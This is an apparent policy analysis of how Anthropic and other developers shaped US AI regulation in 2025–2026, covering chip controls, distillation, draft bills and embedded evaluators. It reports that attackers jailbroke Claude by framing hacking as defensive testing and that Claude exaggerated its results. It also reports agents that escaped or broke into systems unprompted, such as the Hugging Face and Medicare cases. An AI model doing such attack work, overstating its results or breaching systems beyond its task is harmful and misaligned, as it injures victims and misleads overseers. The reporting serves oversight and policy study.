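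The NSA's warning deserves to be taken seriously. The agency has expert cryptographers, and a false alarm would damage its reputation. Checking the mathematics doesn't require access to the unreleased models, so a developer can't compromise the check by supplying the wrong model. The NSA also gathers intelligence partly by breaking codes, so it gives up potential intelligence when it draws attention to a weak one. But its backing is not fully independent, because the government and the companies were consulting closely on what to disclose.

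The warning also supports only part of the companies' account. It makes it more likely that the weaknesses exist, but it is not evidence of how much of the work the AI did or whether the government and the companies spoke at the right time. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements. A short joint notice on the first day might have prevented some of that.

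### The five questions

Anthropic supplied unusually direct evidence of risk, since officials and companies could use the model themselves. After the shutdown it also supplied a draft standard, a scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures that it began writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The rating depends on how much ability a failure unlocks, how many kinds of attack that ability applies to, and how easy the failure is to find and use. The scale would help governments decide when to step in. Anthropic says the June weakness would have scored low, so the company has an interest in how its partners define the levels.

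UK AISI could test the model, partners could try it on their own software, and maintainers could confirm individual flaws. The public could see the British results and the patches that followed, but not the NSA's benchmarks or the evidence behind the June directive. For the December findings, the public has only statements from the two companies and the US government.

The executive order binds no developer, but the export controls did bind Anthropic, and the company and its customers bore nearly all of the burden. A smaller developer with a single product might not have survived 19 days without sales, so if the government keeps using this power without clear rules, it will threaten small companies more than large ones.

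Government action changed more visibly here than in any of the earlier cases. Within two months of the announcement, an administration that had rejected such rules set up a system for examining models before release, and within another ten days it had forced a model off the market. A president can reverse these changes without Congress, because they rest on an executive order and discretionary export controls.

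Some federal response would probably have come in 2026 without Mythos. A source told Axios that the White House was already working on a security framework before Mythos was announced (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Within weeks of the announcement, GPT-5.5 was available, with skills comparable to those of the first version of Mythos that UK AISI tested. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 as an ordinary product, and officials might have treated it as one. Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back, and to tell the Treasury and the banks why, probably made the response faster and more urgent than the test scores alone would have.

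## Evidence against Chinese developers and the case for chip controls

In the earlier cases, developers supplied evidence for rules that would also apply to them. On chip exports, Anthropic and OpenAI have supplied evidence about foreign rivals. The rules Anthropic wants would mainly affect those rivals and Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for AI.

### How the controls work and who wants them

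In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because a Taiwanese company manufactures most of Nvidia's chips. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies. But a Chinese developer could still rent time on someone else's chips in a country such as Malaysia.

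Anthropic argues that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain a decisive advantage, and that computing power is the one ingredient China can't easily replace. Chip controls also affect foreign developers that aren't subject to American safety laws. They would help Anthropic's business too, by raising its Chinese rivals' costs and reducing competition for scarce chips.

Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, argues that they push China to build its own chip industry and give the market to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. In 2025 Semafor noted that Anthropic's support for stronger controls set it apart from Microsoft and Nvidia. Commercial interest doesn't explain every position, though. OpenAI competes with the same Chinese companies as Anthropic, yet Sam Altman told reporters in August 2025 that his instinct was that export controls don't work.

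### Anthropic's figures on chips and smuggling

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits for China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025), Anthropic also wanted countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before they could host certain data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies.

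The next month Anthropic defended the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. According to Brookings, the rule sorted countries into close allies, adversaries and a middle tier of about 150. Buyers in the middle tier could get the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) recommended lowering this limit because smugglers could place several orders just below it.

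Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave the detailed case for chip controls. Huawei's newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's. Since late 2021, American developers had been increasing their training compute fivefold each year, compared with threefold for Chinese developers. If those rates continued for three years, the gap would grow by a factor of about 4.6.

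Most of these figures came from named outside sources and can be checked, but some of the conclusions are weak. The submission credited export controls with slowing China down, but it dates the start of the slowdown to late 2021, almost a year before the October 2022 controls. Anthropic's summary also blamed chip restrictions for Chinese companies needing two to four times as much power for similar results. In the longer submission, DeepSeek's founder attributes part of that gap to less efficient use of data, which a chip shortage doesn't explain.

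Anthropic's smuggling claims caused the most heated argument. It mentioned processors hidden in prosthetic baby bumps and others packed with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson called these "tall tales" and said America could not win in AI by manipulating regulators. Both incidents had happened, but the baby bump hid ordinary computer processors, and the lobster shipment contained 70 graphics cards, far too few to train a frontier model.

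Better evidence of smuggling came from the government. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If the suspicions are right, the smuggling was far larger than Anthropic's examples suggested. But the Commerce Department says it opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024, so it didn't need Anthropic's evidence to identify the problem.

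### The hacking campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation the company had detected that September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

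A human operator chose each target. The hackers' software then divided the attack into small tasks and presented them to Claude as defensive testing for a security firm. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made decisions at four to six points in each campaign. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work.

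Senator Chris Murphy responded that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He accused them of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, made the narrower complaint that Anthropic published no technical traces of the attack. Reports on hacking campaigns normally list such traces, including internet addresses and file signatures, so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same attacker. Anthropic also didn't name the victims or show how it had traced the hackers to the Chinese state. It had to correct its first announcement, changing the number of requests Claude had made from thousands per second to thousands in total, often several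 per second.

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. An AI can carry out most of the steps in an attack while a person makes the few choices that determine whether it succeeds. The hackers also relied mostly on widely available tools, so the new part was the coordination.

LeCun's charge fits the report poorly. The hackers used Claude, a closed model, and Anthropic mainly advised defenders to use AI too and share more information about threats. A company inventing a scare about open models would be unlikely to publish a story in which its own safeguards failed. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta was the best-known American developer of openly available models. But the report did advertise Claude's abilities, and Anthropic wanted the government to treat China as a dangerous rival in AI.

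Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities. They could presumably check its account against their own records, but the public could not. UK AISI's tests in 2026 made Anthropic's description of the attack more plausible, although they don't show who was behind it.

The campaign is also weak evidence for chip controls. The hackers used an American model over the internet, so they needed no advanced chips of their own. Better checks on Anthropic's customers would have done more to stop them. The report supports the claim that China would use powerful AI for espionage, but the case for chip controls also depends on whether they would prevent China from getting such AI.

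### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, although Anthropic's terms forbid this.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions and collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

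| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer use |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that ran networks of fake accounts. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and other details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such behaviour is hard to explain as ordinary use. But outsiders saw only Anthropic's description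 of the records, and Anthropic didn't name the other companies that it says confirmed some of its findings.

TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded by publication. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation from OpenAI. The company denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained some text written by OpenAI's models. That denial could be true of the model in the paper without covering what DeepSeek's staff later did with Claude.

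Fortune (2026) raised the question of where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Many critics found the complaint hypocritical because Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books. Hypocrisy weakens the suggestion that only Chinese companies use others' work without permission, but it doesn't make the accusation false.

It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three companies, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. That would be a negligible amount of text when a model is learning from trillions of words, but it matters more in the last stage of training, when developers use far fewer examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones would not have been trivial. Anthropic asserted that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends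 "in significant part" on such extraction, but it published no experiment comparing a model trained with the copied answers to one trained without them.

Anthropic concluded that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a company needs advanced chips to extract and use so much data. This is partly right, since training on Claude's answers takes chips, but Claude produces those answers on American chips. Anthropic has also made its position difficult to refute. In 2025 it cited DeepSeek's difficulties as proof that the controls worked, and in 2026 it explained away Chinese successes as the result of copying. For a fair test, Anthropic would have to say in advance what Chinese progress would show that the controls had failed.

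### What Washington did

The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, a month after Anthropic asked for this, but let Nvidia resume sales that summer. Two weeks after Anthropic urged the government to strengthen the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links that decision to protests from industry and allied countries. Anthropic was not alone in wanting to keep the rule's tiers. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of them, with better treatment for partners such as India.

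The United States loosened its chip controls despite the hacking report. Within a month of the report, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into effect in January. Chipmakers could ship to China up to half as many units of a product as they shipped to US customers, and Chinese buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users.

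The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls again on 19 November 2026, closing much of the gap for rented chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States.

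The rule counts computing power as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 would take about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in California's law. The rule adds together the computing power of linked data centres, and its low threshold makes it harder to spread a large training run over many small sites.

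Anthropic had called for action on foreign data centres in a 2026 policy paper, according to The Decoder. The reasons given for the remote-access rule include cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft", wording that resembles the developers' evidence. But officials and legislators had been working on remote access for some time. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill on it in 2025, which has passed the House (ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). By August 2026 a small group in the administration was already drafting the rule (The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*).

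A scandal probably determined when BIS issued the rule. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. BIS then, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The same document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic had defended.

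Congress may further restrict chip sales to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies had lobbied the administration to remove or soften such provisions. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December.

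### The five questions

Anthropic supplied evidence of risks from its rivals, backed chip controls politically and made some specific proposals, such as a lower licence threshold. OpenAI mainly contributed its account of DeepSeek's conduct.

Outsiders could check the chip figures and many of the smuggling cases, but they had to rely on companies' descriptions of their own records for the hacking and the distillation. OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek adds some support to Anthropic's, but both companies compete with DeepSeek. A government agency could inspect the account records in confidence and publish its conclusion, much as UK AISI did with its tests of models.

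The controls apply to Chinese developers, chip exporters and data centres abroad. Nvidia bears much of the cost, and Anthropic bears very little. Anthropic has given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, and the Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the most advanced closed models, possibly including Anthropic's own. These costs are small compared with what Anthropic could gain if its Chinese competitors fell behind.

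Because of changes in government policy, Chinese companies can buy stronger Nvidia chips than they could when Anthropic made its submissions in 2025, but they will find it harder to rent the best ones abroad.

Most of these policy changes would probably have happened without the developers' evidence. The controls predate that evidence, the biggest decisions of 2025 went against Anthropic's position, and the remote-access rule followed years of official concern and a scandal at Nvidia. The distillation accusations may have given legislators another reason to act in 2026, but nobody has shown that they changed any votes.

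We can't tell from a company's motive whether its evidence is true. A company that sincerely feared Chinese AI would want to keep chips from Chinese developers, and so would one that only wanted to sell more of its own product. Nvidia would play down smuggling whether it was rare or common, so its denials don't settle the question either. The prosecutors' cases are more informative than either company's statements because a court can test the prosecutors' claims.

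## Anthropic's draft federal bill and the FRONTIER Act

By the end of June 2026, the federal government was testing AI models and had forced Anthropic to take two models offline, but Congress had passed no law designed for either purpose. That month, Anthropic asked Congress to make safety testing compulsory and to let the government block dangerous models. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. When a draft of Anthropic's bill leaked in October, safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

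### From transparency to testing

In his June essay, Amodei explained why Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency laws. As in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, the company had thought it too early for detailed rules and expected disclosure to produce the evidence for a better law later. Mythos's hacking ability convinced him that the risks had arrived. He thought biological risks might follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after.

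Amodei's account leaves out that he asked the Senate for mandatory testing in 2023, a year before Anthropic resisted most enforcement in California that would come before any harm occurred. The 2026 position at least has much better evidence behind it.

He modelled the new rules on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Frontier models would be tested and audited, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. He added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

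Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay. According to Quartz (2026), it covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The tests would look for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the timing deliberate, because Congress was negotiating a deal on preemption largely without Anthropic's input.

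### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks renewed his charge of regulatory capture in August (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). He predicted that models would wait for testing and approval much as Americans queue for driving licences at the DMV, a state office, while China's developers would face no such delay. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, citing exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

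Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a developer could release a model without permission, and the government would have to act to stop it. Sacks's objection about queues would be serious if every model needed approval before release. It applies better to Amodei's own comparison with aviation, where a manufacturer needs a certificate before its aircraft can carry passengers.

Amodei's reply holds for start-ups but not for every smaller competitor. For example, a company that earns $600 million a year from AI and trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would need independent testing of that model under Anthropic's framework. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't apply, because its threshold is 10^26 operations. Anthropic's lower threshold has a good safety reason, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, but it would also cover some companies that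 Congress was prepared to leave alone.

### The two texts side by side

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The FRONTIER Act column below is based on the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

*Politico* published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes a 37-page document marked privileged and confidential, last edited on 29 September, with penalties left blank. The draft never mentions Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. The column on Anthropic's draft combines Rijo's description with those in *Anthropic’s weak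 AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Size test for developers | Evaluators only for those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years; lighter duties from $50 million and $1 billion | $500 million in revenue |
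| Who may evaluate | Organisations with a Commerce Department licence | Organisations that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who pays | The developer hires the evaluator, under conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce writes | The developer may pay, if the amount doesn't depend on the result |
| How often | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Harm that justifies a halt | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
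| Who orders a halt | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court in Washington, if Commerce petitions it |
| Length of a halt | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | 45 days at first |
| Updating standards | Commerce sets minimum requirements and reviews those for safety frameworks every year | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
| State laws overridden | Catastrophic-risk rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | The same, plus state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

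Both texts let the developer choose its evaluator. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would require the evaluator to have a licence. To get one, an evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

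Bullock (2026) had made a similar argument about Illinois's audits in July, writing in *Congress Should Do Something* that only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. The FRONTIER Act weakens even that deterrent, because it protects licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Its system would therefore work only if Commerce were willing to refuse and revoke licences.

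The two texts also differ in who must act first when a model looks dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's training, release or internal use on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A longer order would need a written finding, which a court could overturn only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

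Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a court before any halt took effect. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

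The FRONTIER Act already offers a lot of protection from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic had good reason to want after the June shutdown. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from using another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to throw out an export-control directive that rested on that ground. Anthropic's draft would go further by requiring the government to win in court before it could act.

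Developers that defied an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, or about $178 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be less than 6% of its daily revenue. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably do more to make executives comply.

### Who could tighten the rules later

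Hashim's complaint that the bill is too rigid is probably the most important in the long run. Anthropic's draft would override the main state laws without letting Commerce develop standards to replace them, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. That is an odd choice for a company whose leaders expect AI to change quickly. Hashim notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027.

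The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce more discretion. The department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and could then update them. As an example of why this matters, Bullock says that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for leaving technical details to licensed evaluators, who can adapt faster than legislators can amend a statute.

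The FRONTIER Act, however, lets Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If somebody found a way to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Commerce could not extend the rules to it. Anthropic's lower compute threshold is better on this point.

The two texts take the same basic approach to preemption. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the FRONTIER Act would override. Both texts leave states free to protect children, and the FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general enforce its rules if they opt in. Discussing the June draft in July, Bullock called it a very reasonable compromise to replace state transparency, audit and reporting laws with strong federal versions. He opposed that draft because it would have overridden far more.

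The FRONTIER Act still has a timing problem, which the advocacy group ARI criticised. It would preempt state laws immediately, but developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework and Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Evaluators' duties would start even later, a year after Commerce licenses the first evaluator able to do the work. Congress could fix this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins. ARI also objected that the preemption never expires.

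### A serious risk that isn't imminent

Suppose an evaluator reports in March that an upgrade planned for the autumn would probably help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the developer's safeguards wouldn't prevent it. The upgrade would pose no immediate danger, because it wouldn't have been released yet.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the evaluator would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. By day 30 the developer would have to send that judgement to Commerce and publish a redacted copy of the report. Commerce could order a further assessment at any point. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million a day if the developer skipped a step or broke its own framework.

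The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to fix the problem, though. It penalizes a company for failing to answer the evaluator, but not for giving a poor answer. Bullock noticed much the same weakness in the June draft. Commerce might be able to close this gap, because its regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but a court could read that phrase as applying only to evaluators.

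The Secretary might also try an emergency order. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, the risk could be present in March even if the harm was months away. A judge could well reject that reading, because it would make "imminent" almost meaningless. If so, the government could still use export controls, since the bill bans the use of other laws only for imminent risks. Officials would then face fewer procedural limits when the danger was less urgent, which the sponsors presumably didn't intend.

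The government could do less under Anthropic's draft. The risk wasn't imminent, so a petition to the court would fail and the duty to warn Commerce within 72 hours wouldn't apply. Commerce couldn't respond by raising its standards, and states couldn't impose their own disclosure or testing rules. Commerce could wait and petition in the autumn, but the developer might have released the upgrade by then.

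It is less clear whether export controls would remain available. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model, but Cimino maintains that it doesn't replace export controls or other national-security powers. A final bill would have to settle this, because the government used export controls in June.

### The critics and Anthropic's defence

Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety, and that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Calvin agreed on the second point and said the draft made him "viscerally angry". But Hashim thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

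The FRONTIER Act also covers part of what the escape provisions in Anthropic's draft address, so those provisions are a smaller advantage than they might seem. The Act would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if no one is hurt, which would close the gap in SB 53 that OpenAI's July escape exposed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's defence at length and answers it. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legal language, which didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He compared the court procedure for blocking models to the one for urgent workplace dangers. He said the power to block models needed protection against abuse, but acknowledged that the bar for using it mustn't be so high that the government never could.

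Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary harms, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, under a formal procedure that the developer could quickly challenge. He is right if a model really is about to cause a catastrophe, because a company may be able to recover the money it loses from a wrongful halt, while nobody can undo a mass poisoning. But his approach depends on officials using the power well, and he accepts that they might abuse it, or the threat of it.

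Cimino's defence of the harm threshold was stronger. Anthropic had taken the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from Californian law, and the FRONTIER Act uses them too, so the objection that they are too high applies to both texts. He conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Cimino said that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, but that some members wouldn't support any bill without preemption. As a concession, he said Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz answered that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard, so by Anthropic's own rule it shouldn't have overridden state law.

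Amodei later said that the preemption text went too far and that he hadn't read it. This is believable, since few chief executives read every draft their lobbyists write, but preemption was among the most disputed questions in American AI policy, and Anthropic had already given the text to legislators. A congressional office that receives a draft from Anthropic can't assume the draft matches what Amodei writes in his essays.

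### Where the bills stand

Neither text is law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026), and there were no reports of a vote on it by early December. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Anthropic's draft had no sponsor or bill number when it leaked.

On 29 September one senator's objection stopped a bill in the Senate that would have made review of advanced AI models mandatory. The Senate can pass a bill quickly without a recorded vote only if nobody objects, so the failure doesn't show how many senators opposed it. In July, disagreements with Anthropic had reportedly held up a deal between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The market-news service Newsquawk relayed that story from *Punchbowl*, which relied on unnamed sources. The dispute was reportedly over whether Commerce should have continuing power to seek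 court orders against models, but it isn't clear which side Anthropic took.

### The five questions

Anthropic supplied its most complete draft standard yet, a bill that a member of Congress could have introduced after filling in a few blanks. It had also promised substantial money to promote its June proposals.

The June framework was public from the start, but only a few congressional offices could check the bill until somebody leaked it. Within days of the leak, lawyers and writers had found problems that Anthropic agreed to fix. This is a good reason to publish such drafts, especially when a company has publicly promised something stronger.

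Both bills would mainly bind large American developers. Anthropic's would also cover some smaller companies, but it would impose lighter requirements on every company it covered. The court procedure would protect every developer, though Anthropic had the most recent reason to want it.

The draft has not changed any law. Its critics worried that legislators would treat it as the strictest regulation a safety-minded company thought reasonable and weaken their own bills to match. The reaction to the leak probably made this outcome less likely.

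The FRONTIER Act doesn't seem to have depended on Anthropic's draft, since Obernolte and Trahan had circulated most of its main ideas by June. But Anthropic influenced it in other ways. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the news about Mythos had motivated her to support a federal bill, and the June version took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Anthropic's evidence about Mythos probably influenced federal legislation more than its draft bill did.

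## Outside evaluators, the White House accord and proposals to slow the frontier

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft would both require outside evaluation of frontier models, but Congress has passed neither. Companies still have wide discretion over what they report and when. The problem with this discretion became clearer in 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack.

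OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face in July was the first of many. Fortune reported that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened in June but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Anthropic had reported four cases of its own by the end of September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and Meta had also disclosed an incident.

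A company needs some time to work out what happened before it reports, but the Australian government couldn't search its own records for damage until it knew about the breach. California's SB 53 would have been little help, because it has companies report incidents to a Californian agency and, when nobody is hurt, covers an escape only in narrow circumstances.

These disclosures are believable, since a company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures. But they are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because outsiders can't count the cases a company missed or didn't disclose. They may also leave out what the company knew beforehand. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

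### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models.

Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened during development, months before a pre-release test would have been run. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an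 interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is correct.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic had already named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions behind it and talk to employees.

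Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR publishes its own results and Anthropic can't veto the conclusions. Anthropic can remove any non-public information, but METR may disclose that Anthropic did so and whether a finding depended on the missing material.

METR's first reports under these terms came out on 5 November. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more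 informative.

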